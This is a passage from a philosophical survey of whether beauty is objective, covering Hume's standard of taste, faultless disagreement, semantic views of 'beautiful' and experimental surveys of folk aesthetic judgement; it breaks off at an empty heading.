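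But people can be persuaded of things that aren't true. Advertisers also use metaphors, comparisons, repetition and gestures, and their customers may come to see a family car as dynamic. If the critic's reasons don't logically support her verdict, we may wonder what makes her more than a well-informed advertiser. *Why Aesthetic Value Judgements Cannot Be Justified* argues from Sibley's thesis to a sceptical conclusion. Sibley himself thinks there is nothing to explain. He says that asking how the critic's methods work is like asking why your companion agrees that a book is red when you take it into a good light. But almost everyone with normal eyesight agrees about the book's colour, whereas Sibley admits that disputes over aesthetic terms sometimes go "helplessly unsettled". He says a critic who has tried everything can only conclude that either she or her audience lacks sensitivity, but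 he doesn't say how to tell which.

Still, the critic often directs people to features that really are in the work, and anyone can check that Icarus is there. Her audience can also look again without her and see whether the effect lasts. This makes it reasonable to think that some verdicts are better informed than others, and a moderate objectivist needs little more than that. But this argument supports claims about balance or tension better than it supports overall verdicts. *Aesthetic and Non‐Aesthetic* (Sibley, 2001; first published in 1965) treats verdicts as a separate kind of judgement because they are purely evaluative. Two critics could agree that a painting is serene, finely balanced and a little cold, and still disagree about whether it is good.

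### The comparison with morality

None of this gives much help to robust objectivists, who think that beauty would exist even if ideal critics felt nothing. Hanson's argument might. She doesn't try to show that robust objectivism about beauty is true. She argues that philosophers who accept the same view about morality have no good reason for treating beauty differently. Besides the contrasts she calls "Pleasure" and "Dependence", she considers three others that people might use to defend an argument like this:

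1. Judging that something is beautiful essentially involves a feeling, whereas judging that something is wrong does not.
2. If judgements on some subject essentially involve feelings, then realism about that subject is false.
3. So realism about beauty faces a problem that realism about morality does not.

Hanson asks what reason there is to believe the first premise, and she doesn't challenge the second. Each of the three contrasts is a possible reason to believe the first.

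"Descriptions" is the claim that you can judge an action from a description of it, but not the beauty of a painting. Hanson's explanation is again that a description doesn't show you how the painting looks. The need for a feeling couldn't explain the contrast by itself, because people have strong feelings about things they know only from descriptions, such as outrages in the news. If there is a special aesthetic pleasure that descriptions can't produce, the natural explanation is again that they don't show how a thing looks. Hanson adds that if you spell out a proof line by line, your listener can judge its beauty, so the contrast may be between things we perceive and things we don't, with no special connection to beauty.

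"Acquaintance" is the claim that you have to see a thing for yourself to judge that it is beautiful. On this view, you can judge that your friend Betty acted wrongly without having been there, but you can't judge that the Torre del Oro in Seville is beautiful until you have seen it. Hanson replies that this depends on what counts as seeing for yourself. If you have to be in the presence of the thing, the claim is false, because a photograph of a tower or the score of a sonata can be enough. If you only have to know how the thing looks or sounds, the claim is false of proofs, if proofs can be beautiful. If they can't, and beauty is always a matter of looks and sounds, the claim is only that you need to know about the features that matter, which is equally true when you judge Betty. If you have to be aware of every property the thing has, nobody who judges anything beautiful meets that standard.

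"Principles" is the most interesting of the three, because Hanson accepts that the contrast is probably real. Most people agree that keeping a promise counts in favour of an action and that lying counts against it. Nobody has found principles about beauty that are nearly as widely accepted, and Kant thought that no rule could compel someone to acknowledge that a thing is beautiful. Feelings could explain this contrast, but Hanson uses an example from the philosopher Robert Audi to suggest another explanation. You recognise your friend Karl by the look of his eyebrows and how they sit with his nose and hairline, and you might fail to recognise him if something covered them. Yet you don't reason from the eyebrows to Karl, and you probably couldn't describe them well enough to try. Recognising Karl isn't a feeling, and it is a fact that he is Karl. People might notice beauty directly in the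 same way, on the basis of features that they find much harder to pick out than the beauty itself.

If that is right, the absence of rules that Sibley described isn't evidence for or against objective beauty. Hanson also notes that philosophers known as particularists think moral judgement doesn't rest on principles, yet many of them are moral realists. It would be odd if a lack of principles refuted realism about beauty but not realism about morality.

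If all her replies succeed, someone who is sure that slavery would be wrong whatever anybody thought of it should take seriously the idea that Venice would be beautiful whatever anybody felt about it. But the argument also works in reverse, so someone who is sure that beauty can't be independent of every possible response, as most aestheticians seem to be, should become less confident that wrongness can. Hanson accepts this and doesn't say which view to give up. Her argument shows only that it is hard to justify combining realism about morality with anti-realism about beauty. Which of the two people should give up depends on which they had more reason to hold, and few philosophers today believe that beauty is robustly objective.

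The failure of five contrasts doesn't rule out a sixth. Evers proposes that people are more willing to call others mistaken when they disagree about morality than when they differ in taste. Zangwill disagrees, saying that those who fail to appreciate the Alhambra, the Moorish palace in Granada, are "not just different but defective". Evers doesn't share this reaction, and he concludes that the case for mind-independent beauty is not particularly strong, since it relies heavily on people having it.

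Here one philosopher's introspection conflicts with another's, although the surveys of lay people support Evers. Hanson's work suggests a reply. She suggests that people may find realism more plausible about morality than about beauty partly because more is at stake in morality, but the stakes don't affect whether there are facts. There is a fact about how many paper clips are in her desk drawer, though hardly anything depends on it. People may likewise be more willing to call their moral opponents mistaken because moral mistakes hurt people, while being bored by the Alhambra harms no one. If so, the difference Evers notices may show only how much people care. This reply removes an objection to mind-independent beauty but adds no evidence that such beauty exists.

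### Artistic merit

Evers is more hopeful about artistic merit, which is less closely tied to what the person judging enjoys. He gives the example of the philosopher Noël Carroll, who stays up all night reading horror novels but doesn't think that any of the hundred or so he has read in the last two years was good. Carroll also buys Stephen King's books obsessively, though he thinks William Golding is a much better writer. This isn't strange, but it would be very strange to look at a vase, find it wholly unattractive and still judge it beautiful. Non-experts also seem more willing to accept an expert's opinion about whether a work is good than about whether it is beautiful.

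People may also be less tolerant of disagreement about artistic merit than about beauty. Evers thinks we should consider cases in which both parties understand the work, know whom it was for and have set aside their prejudices, because otherwise the mistake might just be a failure to do one of these things. Evers thinks that someone who meets all these conditions and still considers Bach's *Goldberg Variations* a bad work of art may clearly seem mistaken. If so, mind-independence is a more promising view of artistic merit than of beauty. This lower tolerance may also explain why Hume's and Budd's examples are so persuasive, since "genius" and "a finer piece of music" are terms of artistic merit.

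This example is easy to overrate, because it is hard to imagine such a person without suspecting that they have missed something after all. There is also a less ambitious way to explain the mistake. Evers suggests that calling something a good work of art may be like calling something a good knife, which means that it does well what knives are for. If art is for giving people valuable experiences, then anyone who thinks the *Goldberg Variations* bad is wrong about what the music can do for a listener. But then the music's merit depends on what human listeners can experience, and a moderate objectivist could say the same. A robust objectivist would have to add that those experiences are valuable whatever anyone thinks of them.

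## What does disagreement about beauty show?

Suppose Ana calls a concrete library beautiful and Ben says it isn't. Many people think disputes like this show that beauty is subjective. Shelley writes in *Is Beauty Subjective?* (2025) that his philosophy students tend to think everyone already knows this, because not everyone likes the same thing.

Shelley raises two simple problems for this reasoning. If disagreement counts in favour of subjectivism, then agreement counts against it, and people rarely argue about whether Mount Fuji or the Taj Mahal is beautiful. Disagreement also doesn't generally make a question subjective. Astronomers disagree about whether there is a ninth planet, several times the size of Earth, at the outer edge of the solar system, but nobody thinks its existence depends on who is looking for it.

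A subjectivist will reply that astronomers know how they could settle their dispute, whereas nothing would settle Ana and Ben's. This is an extra claim, and the argument needs it:

1. People disagree about whether some things are beautiful.
2. Some of these disagreements would survive even if both people knew all the relevant facts, paid full attention and had plenty of practice with things of that kind.
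3. If a disagreement would survive all this, neither person is mistaken.
4. If neither person is mistaken, the responses of the person judging determine whether the thing is beautiful.
5. So, for some things, the responses of the person judging determine whether they are beautiful.

The first premise is obviously true, but each of the others is open to question.

### What could lie behind the dispute

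Ana and Ben might be at odds for several reasons:

- *Different facts.* Ben has seen the library only from the car park, in the rain. Ana has sat in the reading room when the sun comes through the slots in the roof.
- *Inattention.* Ben has been in the reading room too, but he was looking for the toilets.
- *Different comparisons.* Ana means that the library is beautiful for a concrete building of the 1960s, while Ben is comparing it with Venice.
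- *Different words.* Ben uses "beautiful" only for things that are pretty or graceful. He agrees that the library is magnificent, which is all that Ana meant.
- *Different sensibilities.* Both of them know the building well, have looked at a lot of architecture and use the word in the same way. Heavy grey walls still thrill Ana and depress Ben.

Only a difference in sensibility gives subjectivism any support. If Ben hasn't seen the reading room, or hasn't looked at it properly, he may change his mind when he does. If he and Ana have different comparisons or meanings in mind, they don't really disagree.

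It is hard to know how many disputes result from differences in sensibility, because nobody knows everything about a building or gives it perfect attention. Shelley doubts that disputes about beauty are as hopeless as people say, since he has lost so many of them. He imagines Joan, who finds the middle movement of a late Beethoven quartet slow and boring, and Maya, who tells her that it hints at melody for long stretches and then suddenly breaks into one. After a few more hearings, Joan may hear what Maya hears. But some architects have presumably studied concrete buildings for decades and still can't stand them, and it would be surprising if they had all missed something. The second premise is therefore probably true of some disputes. Better evidence would come from measuring how far people's ratings agree and whether practice brings them closer together.

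Robust objectivists can accept the second premise and reject the third. They can say that Ben may lack the sensitivity to see the library's beauty, as a colour-blind man may never see the difference between two socks however long he looks. But the colour-blind man's friends can prove to him that the socks differ by sorting them the same way each time he shuffles them. Perhaps Ana's friends could sort buildings just as consistently, but that would show only that they share a taste, which Ben doesn't dispute.

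Moderate objectivists have more trouble with the third premise, because they think the standard rests on how people respond under good conditions. If Ana and Ben both meet those conditions, it is hard to see what could make one of them wrong. But moderate objectivists don't have to give up the standard altogether, because the argument's conclusion concerns only some things. The standard might not settle the disagreement about the library and still imply that anyone who prefers Budd's handful of notes to Bach's *Art of Fugue* is mistaken.

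Expressivists reject the fourth premise. They agree that neither Ana nor Ben is mistaken about the library's beauty, but only because they think there is no fact about its beauty, not even one that depends on people's responses. So a dispute that nothing could settle would be awkward for objectivists, but it wouldn't show that subjectivists are right.

### Can two people disagree without either being wrong?

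Shelley thinks disagreement is a problem for subjectivists. Suppose the library is beautiful to Ana because it strikes her that way, and not beautiful to Ben because it doesn't strike him that way. Then Ana can accept everything Ben says, so they have nothing to disagree about, even though they seem to disagree.

When two people disagree about whether something is beautiful, it seems to many people that neither is mistaken. Philosophers call this a *faultless disagreement*. In *Faultless Disagreement*, Kölbel defines it as a case where one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. He thinks most people believe this can happen in matters of taste, but he doesn't think every dispute about taste is faultless. If Ben judges the library's beauty after confusing it with the bus station, he has made a mistake that another look would correct.

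There is a short argument that faultless disagreement is impossible. Let *p* be the claim that the library is beautiful. Slightly simplified, Kölbel's version runs:

1. Ana believes *p*, and Ben believes not-*p*.
2. It is true that *p* if and only if *p*, and the same goes for any other claim.
3. It is a mistake to believe something that isn't true.
4. Suppose *p*. Then not-*p* isn't true, so Ben has made a mistake.
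5. Suppose not-*p*. Then *p* isn't true, so Ana has made a mistake.
6. So either Ana or Ben has made a mistake.

The philosopher Crispin Wright explored a reply to this argument that uses intuitionistic logic, which doesn't let you assume that the library is either beautiful or not beautiful. But a similar argument works even in that logic. Assume that neither Ana nor Ben has made a mistake. If *p* held, Ben would have made one, so *p* doesn't hold. But then Ana has made one, which contradicts the assumption. Wright can accept this and still refuse to say that one of them is mistaken. Kölbel replies that this refusal is little help, because Wright also can't say that neither is mistaken.

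Saying that the claim is neither true nor false makes the problem worse. If it is always a mistake to believe something that isn't true, then Ana and Ben have both made a mistake.

### What Ana's sentence means

Philosophers respond to this argument differently depending on what they think it takes for Ana's sentence, "The library is beautiful", to be true.

| View | When Ana's sentence is true | Do Ana and Ben contradict each other? | Must one of them be mistaken? |
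|---|---|---|---|
| Objectivism | If the library is beautiful by a standard, or as a matter of fact, that is the same for everyone | Yes | Yes |
| Speaker subjectivism | If the library pleases Ana | No | No |
| Contextualism | If the library meets the standard that is relevant when Ana speaks, such as her own or her profession's | Only if the same standard is relevant when Ben speaks | Only if the same standard is relevant when Ben speaks |
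| Relativism | Only relative to a standard: true by Ana's and false by Ben's | Yes | No |
| Expressivism | Never in the ordinary sense, because the sentence voices Ana's admiration | No, but their attitudes clash | No |

Objectivists can easily explain why Ana and Ben seem to contradict each other, but not why neither seems to be at fault. Kölbel points out that two people who disagree about how many people are in a room assume that at least one of them has miscounted, but they don't assume that either is mistaken when they disagree about whether sardines are tasty. An objectivist who insists that somebody is always wrong leaves this difference unexplained. A more careful objectivist might say that Ana and Ben have both judged as they should, although one of them has a false belief. Kölbel finds this puzzling, since someone who has all the evidence and reasons perfectly shouldn't believe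 a falsehood, and someone whose evidence isn't good enough should withhold judgement.

This objection seems stronger against moderate objectivists than against robust ones. Robust objectivists think that beauty might be hidden from even the best observers, so good judgement could lead people astray. Moderate objectivists can't easily say this, because on their view good judgement sets the standard. *Absolutists*, who think that judgements of beauty are true or false without being relative to a judge, have tried to give a better answer. *An Absolutist Theory of Faultless Disagreement in Aesthetics* argues against inferring relativism from faultless disagreement.

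Speaker subjectivists can easily explain why nobody is at fault, but they turn the dispute into a misunderstanding. On their view, Ana means that the library pleases her and Ben means that it doesn't please him. If Ana said that she had a headache, it would be absurd for Ben to reply, "No, I don't," yet "No, it isn't" is a natural reply to "The library is beautiful." Shelley thinks that subjectivists could keep their view by saying that Ana and Ben are wrong to think they disagree, but they would then have to explain how two competent speakers could be so confused about their own conversation.

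Contextualists have more options, because the relevant standard needn't be Ana's own. If she and Ben are judging an architecture prize, they may both be talking about the jury's standard. They then contradict each other, but one of them is wrong about what that standard implies. If each has a separate standard in mind, neither need be wrong, but they no longer contradict each other. So contextualists can explain either disagreement or faultlessness, but have difficulty explaining both at once. Their best reply is that Ana and Ben are arguing about which standard to adopt. That makes sense if they have to choose a building for the prize, but less sense if Ana finds Ben's opinion in an old diary, because she can disagree with it even though they have no decision to make together. In *Faultless Disagreement*, Zakkou (2019) defends contextualism about personal taste against philosophers who think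 that only relativism about truth can explain such disagreement.

Relativists, including Kölbel and John MacFarlane, think that Ben rejects exactly the claim that Ana accepts, but that the claim is true only relative to a standard of taste. They can then replace the principle that it is a mistake to believe something untrue with a weaker one, that it is a mistake to believe something untrue by your own standard. On this view, Ana and Ben contradict each other, but neither has made a mistake.

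MacFarlane's version adds that the relevant standard belongs to whoever is assessing the claim. If Ana stops liking concrete in ten years, she should then count her earlier claim as untrue and take it back, although she did nothing wrong in making it. This fits the listener who once found Bach's fugues monotonous and now thinks she was wrong. It fits less well with people who grow to like coffee, since they may see no need to take back their childhood complaints.

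It is also unclear why contradicting each other in the relativist's sense should count as disagreeing. Suppose "It is raining" expresses a claim that is true on Monday and false on Tuesday. If Ana accepts it on Monday and Ben rejects it on Tuesday, they don't disagree. Relativists need to explain why people disagree when they differ in taste but not when they only judge the claim on different dates. They also need to explain why Ana would argue with Ben about taste if she knew he believed what he ought to believe. Some relativists therefore borrow an idea from expressivism and say that people who disagree about taste are refusing to share each other's perspective.

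Expressivists have the best explanation of why people argue about beauty. If Ana wants the council to save the library and Ben wants the council to demolish it, they are at odds, even though a wish is neither true nor false. Admiration and distaste might clash in the same way. But Ben can also say, "If the library is beautiful, the council should keep it," without admiring the library. If Ana then persuades him that it is beautiful, he can conclude that the council should keep it. This looks like an ordinary valid argument, which it can be only if "beautiful" means the same thing in both premises. If the word's meaning consists in voicing admiration, expressivists need to explain how it keeps that meaning after "if". They have proposed several answers, but none is as simple as saying that "The library is beautiful" is true or false.

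Evidence raises another difficulty. If Ana learns that an architect she respects finds the library clumsy, it seems reasonable for her to become less confident that it is beautiful. Simion and Kelp, in *Aesthetic Disagreement, Aesthetic Testimony, and Defeat*, argue that if evidence can undermine judgements of beauty in this way, there is some reason to worry about both contextualism and relativism. If Ana's own standard is what matters, it isn't obvious why someone else's reaction should make her less confident. Perhaps the architect's standard is close to hers, and he may know better than she does what she would think after a closer look. That explanation works for experts with similar tastes, but Ana may also take seriously a critic whose taste is quite unlike hers.

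No view explains everything well, and philosophers disagree about how much this matters. *The Semantic Significance of Faultless Disagreement* notes that people have used these cases as evidence both for and against contextualism, relativism and realism, and considers whether they should be treated as much less important. Even a correct account of the word "beautiful" would leave other questions about beauty open. Zouhar (2019) describes a division of labour in which a semantic theory gives the truth conditions of judgements of beauty and someone else works out what beauty is. For example, an error theorist could agree with objectivists about what Ana's sentence means but hold that nothing makes it true.

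### What ordinary people say

Philosophers who discuss faultless disagreement often rely on their own impression that nobody is at fault, or on what they assume most people think. In *Can Folk Aesthetics ground Aesthetic Realism?*, Cova and Pain (2012) tested what people think by giving 60 French undergraduates short stories about disagreements, including one in which two people hear a nightingale and only one finds its song beautiful. Most participants said that neither person was right or wrong, about as often as they did for disputes over whether food tastes good. But it would be rash to generalise from 60 students in Paris.

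Cova, Olivola and colleagues (2019), in *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum?*, therefore repeated the test with 2,392 people in 19 countries, including Brazil, Bulgaria, India, Iran, Japan and the United States. Participants described something that they found very beautiful, then imagined meeting someone who said that he did not find it beautiful at all. They chose between three descriptions of the situation:

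- One of them is correct and the other is not (7%).
- Both are correct (41%).
- Neither is correct, and it makes no sense to talk about correctness here (52%).

The few people who said that only one person was correct were also less sure of their answer than the others. This answer was the least popular in every region, ranging from 4.8% in Europe to 22.0% in South and Southeast Asia. Regions differed more over the other two answers. In East Asia 54.0% said that both people were correct, while in South America 68.8% said that it made no sense to talk about correctness. Participants with more education, and those who did better on puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer, were less likely to say that only one person was correct. People who had specialised in philosophy were more likely to give that answer, but only 17% of them did.

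The wording may have affected these results. If the stranger says only that he doesn't *find* the thing beautiful, he may be reporting his own reaction, and that report could be correct whether or not the thing is beautiful. Cova and colleagues tested this with 214 people in the United States. Some read about two people who disagreed over whether a distant tower was round, and others about two people who disagreed over whether a painting was beautiful, with similarly cautious wording in both stories. About 70% said only one person was correct about the tower, against 13% for the painting. When another group read a version in which one person says "This painting is beautiful" and the other denies it outright, the figure for the painting rose to 23%. So the original wording probably exaggerated how many people reject a single right answer, but it doesn't fully explain the difference between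 paintings and towers.

In *Further exploration of anti-realist intuitions about aesthetic judgment*, Andow thinks the choice of answers exaggerates it too. Someone who feels that beauty is somehow different from shape can express this only by rejecting the answer that one person is right. Andow mentions an earlier study of colour in which 47% of participants, given a similar choice, said there was no fact of the matter about whether a tomato is red. When other researchers asked about colour differently, 72% agreed that there was an absolute fact.

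Andow asked each participant, in Britain and the United States, two kinds of question. One was a choice like the one Cova and Pain had used. The other asked how far participants agreed that, in reality, an object is either beautiful or not, regardless of what the people in the story think. When the story was about two people from different cultures, only one participant out of 142 chose the answer that one person was right and the other wasn't, but 17% agreed to some extent that there was a fact of the matter, and another 14% took no side. The results were similar when the two people came from the same culture, and when the story was instead about one man who changed his mind overnight.

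People's answers to questions about error are hard to reconcile with expressivism, even though the evidence above seems to support it. Andow asked whether a painting can seem more beautiful than it really is, and whether someone can experience a beautiful painting as ugly. On average, participants said yes to between four and five of his six questions about beauty and ugliness. In a later study, he described John looking at a car in perfect conditions, with nothing wrong with his eyesight. For each kind of error about the car's beauty or ugliness, at least 77% of participants still said that John could be making it. If judgements of beauty only expressed approval or disapproval, it would be hard to see what John could be getting wrong.

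Andow suggests that people may think judgements of beauty can be correct or incorrect, but only relative to very specific circumstances. On this view, John could be right on Monday, change his mind, and be right again on Tuesday, because the standard has shifted. To test this, Andow described a case in which John finds a car ugly, closes his eyes for one second, opens them and finds it beautiful, although nothing else has changed. Participants were now almost evenly split, with 41% of the 61 agreeing that there was a fact of the matter and 46% disagreeing. But the sample was small, and Andow acknowledges that people may have been responding to the change from an unspecified "object" to a car.

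Andow's participants were also about as willing to say that someone could be wrong about whether a roller coaster is fun as about whether something is beautiful. Few philosophers would conclude from this that fun is independent of people's responses. Participants may have been thinking of someone who misjudges how much he will enjoy a thing, or who is in an odd mood, and a subjectivist can accept errors like these. So Andow gives good reason to doubt that most people are simple expressivists but, as he says himself, little support for realism.

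### Why a survey can't settle the dispute

Some philosophers think the interesting evidence is in what people do rather than in their survey answers. Contesi, Terrone and colleagues argue in *The Problem of Taste to the Experimental Test* that people say there is no disputing about taste, but then dispute it, defer to experts and dismiss some opinions as absurd. They compare this with employers who sincerely reject racism but pass over applicants with black-sounding names. A questionnaire about the employers' beliefs wouldn't reveal how they behave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry similarly mentions beginners in moral philosophy who say that no moral view is more correct than any other, yet strongly disapprove of anyone who denies this.

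In *Folk Aesthetic Intersubjectivism*, Pietroiusti replies that Contesi and colleagues have misread the philosophers they cite. People who behave as if there were a right answer may do so because they consciously believe there is one, and some of those philosophers seem to have expected people to say so when asked. If that is right, the surveys did refute something philosophers believed.

Behaviour is in some ways better evidence than a survey answer, but it is harder to interpret. Cova and colleagues suggest that Ana may argue with Ben because she wants to change his attitude, and that people may admire "good taste" because they think it reveals intelligence or good character. Neither explanation requires Ana to believe, even unconsciously, that there is a fact about the library's beauty.

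Suppose, though, that researchers found out exactly what everyone believed about whether beauty is objective. Their findings could undermine the argument that realism must be true because it best explains why ordinary people think that some judgements of beauty are correct and others aren't. If ordinary people don't think this, there is nothing to explain. But that wouldn't show that realism is false. Robust objectivists think that the facts about beauty don't depend on what anyone thinks, and that presumably includes what people think about whether beauty is objective. Even subjectivists needn't defer to the majority about this. They think that Ana's delight makes the library beautiful for her, but not that her opinions about philosophy make any philosophical theory true.

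The argument from disagreement requires that some disputes would survive full information, attention and practice, and the surveys don't test this either. Participants in the 19 countries knew only that a stranger didn't find something beautiful, so they couldn't tell whether he had looked at it properly.

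## Can a standard of taste rest on human responses?

Moderate objectivists need a standard of beauty that rests on human responses, even when people respond as differently as Ana and Ben do to the library. The best-known attempt to provide one is Hume's 1757 essay on taste.

### Hume's true judges

Hume thinks beauty belongs to what people feel, not to the things they look at. He calls this feeling "sentiment", and the sentiment that matters here is *approbation*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Aesthetics* describes as a particular kind of pleasure, close to liking or approving. A landscape may produce it at first sight, while a poem may do so only after a good deal of thought. An argument can sometimes correct a reader's first reaction.

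If beauty depends on human responses, everyone's taste seems equally good. Hume thought this absurd, since it would make Ogilby the equal of Milton. He argues that certain qualities naturally please human minds, though something may interfere, just as a man with a fever doesn't trust his own palate. People also treat the colour a thing shows in daylight to a healthy eye as its true colour, even if colours exist only in the senses. Similarly, Hume says, if people in a sound state feel much the same way about a poem, their agreement gives us an idea of perfect beauty.

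Hume explains what a sound state involves with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a barrel of wine that is supposed to be excellent. Both say it is good, but one reports a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everybody laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume calls their sensitivity *delicacy*. He adds that their palates would have been just as good if nobody had emptied the barrel, though this would have been harder to prove.

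Delicacy is one of the five marks of a *true judge*:

- *Delicacy.* A critic without it notices only the most obvious qualities of a work.
- *Practice.* A critic who is new to an art gives confused and hesitant verdicts.
- *Comparison.* Even a crude painting has some bright colour and some likeness to its subject, and it may delight a person who has seen nothing better.
- *Freedom from prejudice.* A critic should forget that the author is her friend or enemy. If she is judging an ancient speech, she should put herself in the position of its original audience.
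- *Good sense.* A critic has to understand how the parts of a work fit together and whether it achieves its purpose.

Few people have all five qualities, and Hume says that the "joint verdict" of those who do is the true standard of taste. He admits that the question of where to find such critics is embarrassing. But he says that whether a particular critic is prejudiced or has good sense is a question of fact, which people can argue about as they argue about other facts.

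Hume doesn't expect true judges to agree about everything. A reader might like Ovid best at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and we choose a favourite author as we choose a friend, because his temperament suits ours. People also respond more warmly to the customs of their own age and country. Hume thinks these differences are blameless and that no standard can settle them. Winegar (2011), in *Good Sense, Art, and Morality in Hume’s ‘Of the Standard of Taste’*, gives the example of two true judges who agree that *Macbeth* and *Othello* are both superb but have different favourites. Ana and Ben disagree more sharply, because one admires the library and the other can't stand it. Hume says blameless differences affect the *degree* of people's praise or blame, so he might have suspected that Ana or Ben lacked one of the five marks.

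Hume is stricter about morality than about fashion. He would not throw out a portrait because the sitter wears a ruff, but he thinks a poem is worse if it describes cruelty without disapproval, and he finds this fault even in Homer. This seems to conflict with his rule against prejudice, since Homer's original audience presumably didn't mind. Winegar thinks the role Hume gives to good sense removes the conflict. In any case, Hume's ideal critics bring some of their moral convictions to their verdicts on beauty, so people with different morals may end up with different standards.

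### Does Hume argue in a circle?

Many philosophers have accused Hume of arguing in a circle. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, quotes a version of the charge from the philosopher Peter Kivy. Slightly reworded, it runs:

1. Good works of art are the ones that good critics approve of.
2. Good critics are the ones with the five marks.
3. Critics with the five marks are the ones who approve of good works of art.

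If this is all we have to go on, we can't identify the good critics until we know which works are good, and we can't know that until we have identified the critics.

Some of the marks of a good critic are easy to check without first settling which works are good, because her good sense and freedom from prejudice show in other parts of her life. Kivy thought the circularity came from practice and comparison, because they seem to require experience of *good* works. Windsor replies that a critic only needs experience of enough works of different kinds. These must include bad ones, or she couldn't tell how bad a bad play is.

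Windsor thinks delicacy is the hard case. The key proved there was iron in the wine, but not that the iron made it worse. A delicate critic has to notice the qualities that are apt to please or displease people, and it is hard to see how anyone could check whether a critic does this without already knowing what is beautiful.

Windsor's solution is that Hume can also identify good works by seeing which ones keep their admirers for centuries and in many countries. By studying these works, people can work out rough rules about what tends to please and use them to test a critic. Windsor imagines a woman and a man in the National Gallery in London arguing about Caravaggio's *Supper at Emmaus*. She points out that a disciple's receding hand is much too large. He accepts that such errors spoil paintings of this kind and admits that he hadn't noticed this one. If this happens with one painting after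 another, they have good evidence that her taste is more delicate than his.

Critics are still needed alongside the rules, because the rules pick out single merits and faults, whereas a critic can judge how good the whole painting is. The rules also have exceptions. An oversized hand, for example, may not be a fault in a cubist painting. And feeling can overrule them. Hume says that the Italian poet Ariosto pleases readers despite his incoherent stories, but that if the incoherence itself pleased them, it wouldn't be a fault.

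Windsor's reply seems to break the circle, but it relies entirely on the test of time. Caravaggio himself fell out of favour in the middle of the seventeenth century, and critics didn't rediscover him until the early twentieth. Anyone who had applied the test to him in 1850 would have got the wrong answer, at least by present opinion. Hume doesn't say how many centuries or countries are enough, and nearly all his examples come from the Western classics.

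The five marks may not suit every art, either. Windsor suggests that some dance music may be best appreciated by people too intoxicated to have much good sense. He thinks Hume should allow for several "worlds" of taste, each with its own works, rules and good critics. Milton would still rank above Ogilby, because both belong to the same world. But if people who love concrete buildings and people who hate them belong to different worlds, Windsor's proposal offers no way to decide between Ana and Ben.

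### Kant's demand for agreement

Kant agreed with Hume that judging a thing beautiful depends on feeling pleasure in it, but he put more emphasis on what the judge asks of other people. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on aesthetic judgement, Kant says that someone who calls a thing beautiful demands that others agree and "rebukes them if they judge otherwise." He doesn't expect their agreement merely because they have usually agreed with him before. The puzzle is how one person's pleasure could entitle him to demand that others agree.

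Part of Kant's answer is that pleasure in beauty is *disinterested*, which means roughly that it neither depends on a desire nor creates one. A hungry man's pleasure at the sight of a loaf isn't disinterested, nor is an owner's pleasure at how much his house is worth. So pleasure in beauty doesn't come from wants that other people may not share.

The rest of Kant's answer concerns two mental powers, imagination and understanding. When you recognise a dog, imagination puts together what you see and understanding applies the concept "dog" to it. When you look at something beautiful, he thinks, the two powers play freely in harmony without settling on a concept, and the pleasure consists in this harmony. Since everyone needs both powers to know anything, everyone should be capable of the pleasure.

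The encyclopedia entry calls this explanation "not particularly plausible", though it says Kant was trying to solve the right problem. Even if he is right about the two powers, the same things may not set them in play in everyone. Nearly everybody has a sense of humour, but people laugh at different jokes. And even if Ben could enjoy the library, it doesn't follow that he ought to.

Still, Kant's demand is a useful test of any standard that rests on responses. Such a standard should explain why someone who doesn't respond to a beautiful thing is missing something, and isn't merely unusual. It isn't clear that Hume's standard does. His true judges have excellent palates, but they seem to know what pleases people in the way a good cook does, and Kant thought beauty involved more than that. A moderate objectivist may have to settle for less than Kant wanted. She could say that some judgements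 of beauty are better than others without saying that everyone has a duty to share them.

### The general formula

Views on which beauty depends on responses have the same basic form:

*x* is beautiful if and only if judges *J* would respond to *x* with *R* in conditions *C*.

The views differ in what they put in place of the letters.

| View | Judges (*J*) | Response (*R*) | Conditions (*C*) |
|---|---|---|---|
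| Simple subjectivism | The person judging | Pleasure | Whatever they happen to be |
| The view that beautiful music is music you would love after a year | The person judging | Love | After knowing the piece for a year |
| Hume, on one reading | True judges, taken together | Approbation | Calm, close and repeated attention |
| McGorrigan | A human critic | An experience of the work as having the value in question | Whatever is ideal for experiencing that work |

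The table includes "on one reading" because Hume's view is hard to classify. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on his aesthetics, he thought that to call something beautiful is to claim that it tends to cause a certain response, which fits the formula. But the entry also describes his verdicts of taste as sentiments that are neither true nor false, which sounds more like expressivism.

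In *Objective Aesthetic Values in Art*, McGorrigan (2015) works out one version of the formula in detail. On his view, a painting is beautiful if and only if some human critic would experience it as beautiful under the best circumstances for looking at that painting, and the same goes for other works and other aesthetic values. The best circumstances vary from work to work. A horror film is perhaps best watched in the dark, but looking at a painting usually requires good light.

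Children may find a family film thrilling while their parents find it witty. No single critic can have both experiences, because nobody can watch the film as a child and as an adult at the same time. McGorrigan's formula requires only that *some* critic in ideal circumstances would have the relevant experience, so the film is both thrilling and witty. If the formula required *every* such critic to have it, the film might be neither.

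This works well for the film, but it has an odd result when critics conflict. McGorrigan accepts that if one ideal critic finds a feature of a work beautiful and another finds it ugly, the feature may give the work both beauty and ugliness. If Ana and Ben are both in ideal circumstances, the library is both beautiful and ugly. Ben is right to call it ugly but wrong to deny that it is beautiful. On the stricter version, which requires every critic to agree, the library is neither beautiful nor ugly, and Ana is wrong to call it beautiful.

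McGorrigan calls his view a moderate objectivism. He thinks ideal critics detect a work's value rather than create it, just as a good clock shows the time without determining it. The value is the work's power to produce valuable experiences, which a painting keeps even when it is locked in a vault. But this power counts as a value only because the experiences are valuable, so beauty still depends on what people can enjoy.

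The word "would" in the formula also needs care. Michael Watkins and James Shelley imagine a shy chameleon that is green in the dark but turns white whenever there is enough light to see it. If "green" meant "would look green to normal people in normal light", the chameleon wouldn't be green in the dark, but it is. Similarly, a beautiful cave painting might crumble as soon as anyone brought in a lamp. The obvious fix is to ask how the judges would respond if the object stayed as it is now.

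The word "ideal" raises a worse problem. McGorrigan says that the ideal circumstances for a work are whichever ones allow people to have the valuable experiences it offers. He admits that this can look empty, as if beautiful things were just those that please people who are well placed to enjoy beautiful things. He needs a way to identify ideal circumstances without already assuming which things are beautiful.

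### Which ideal critic?

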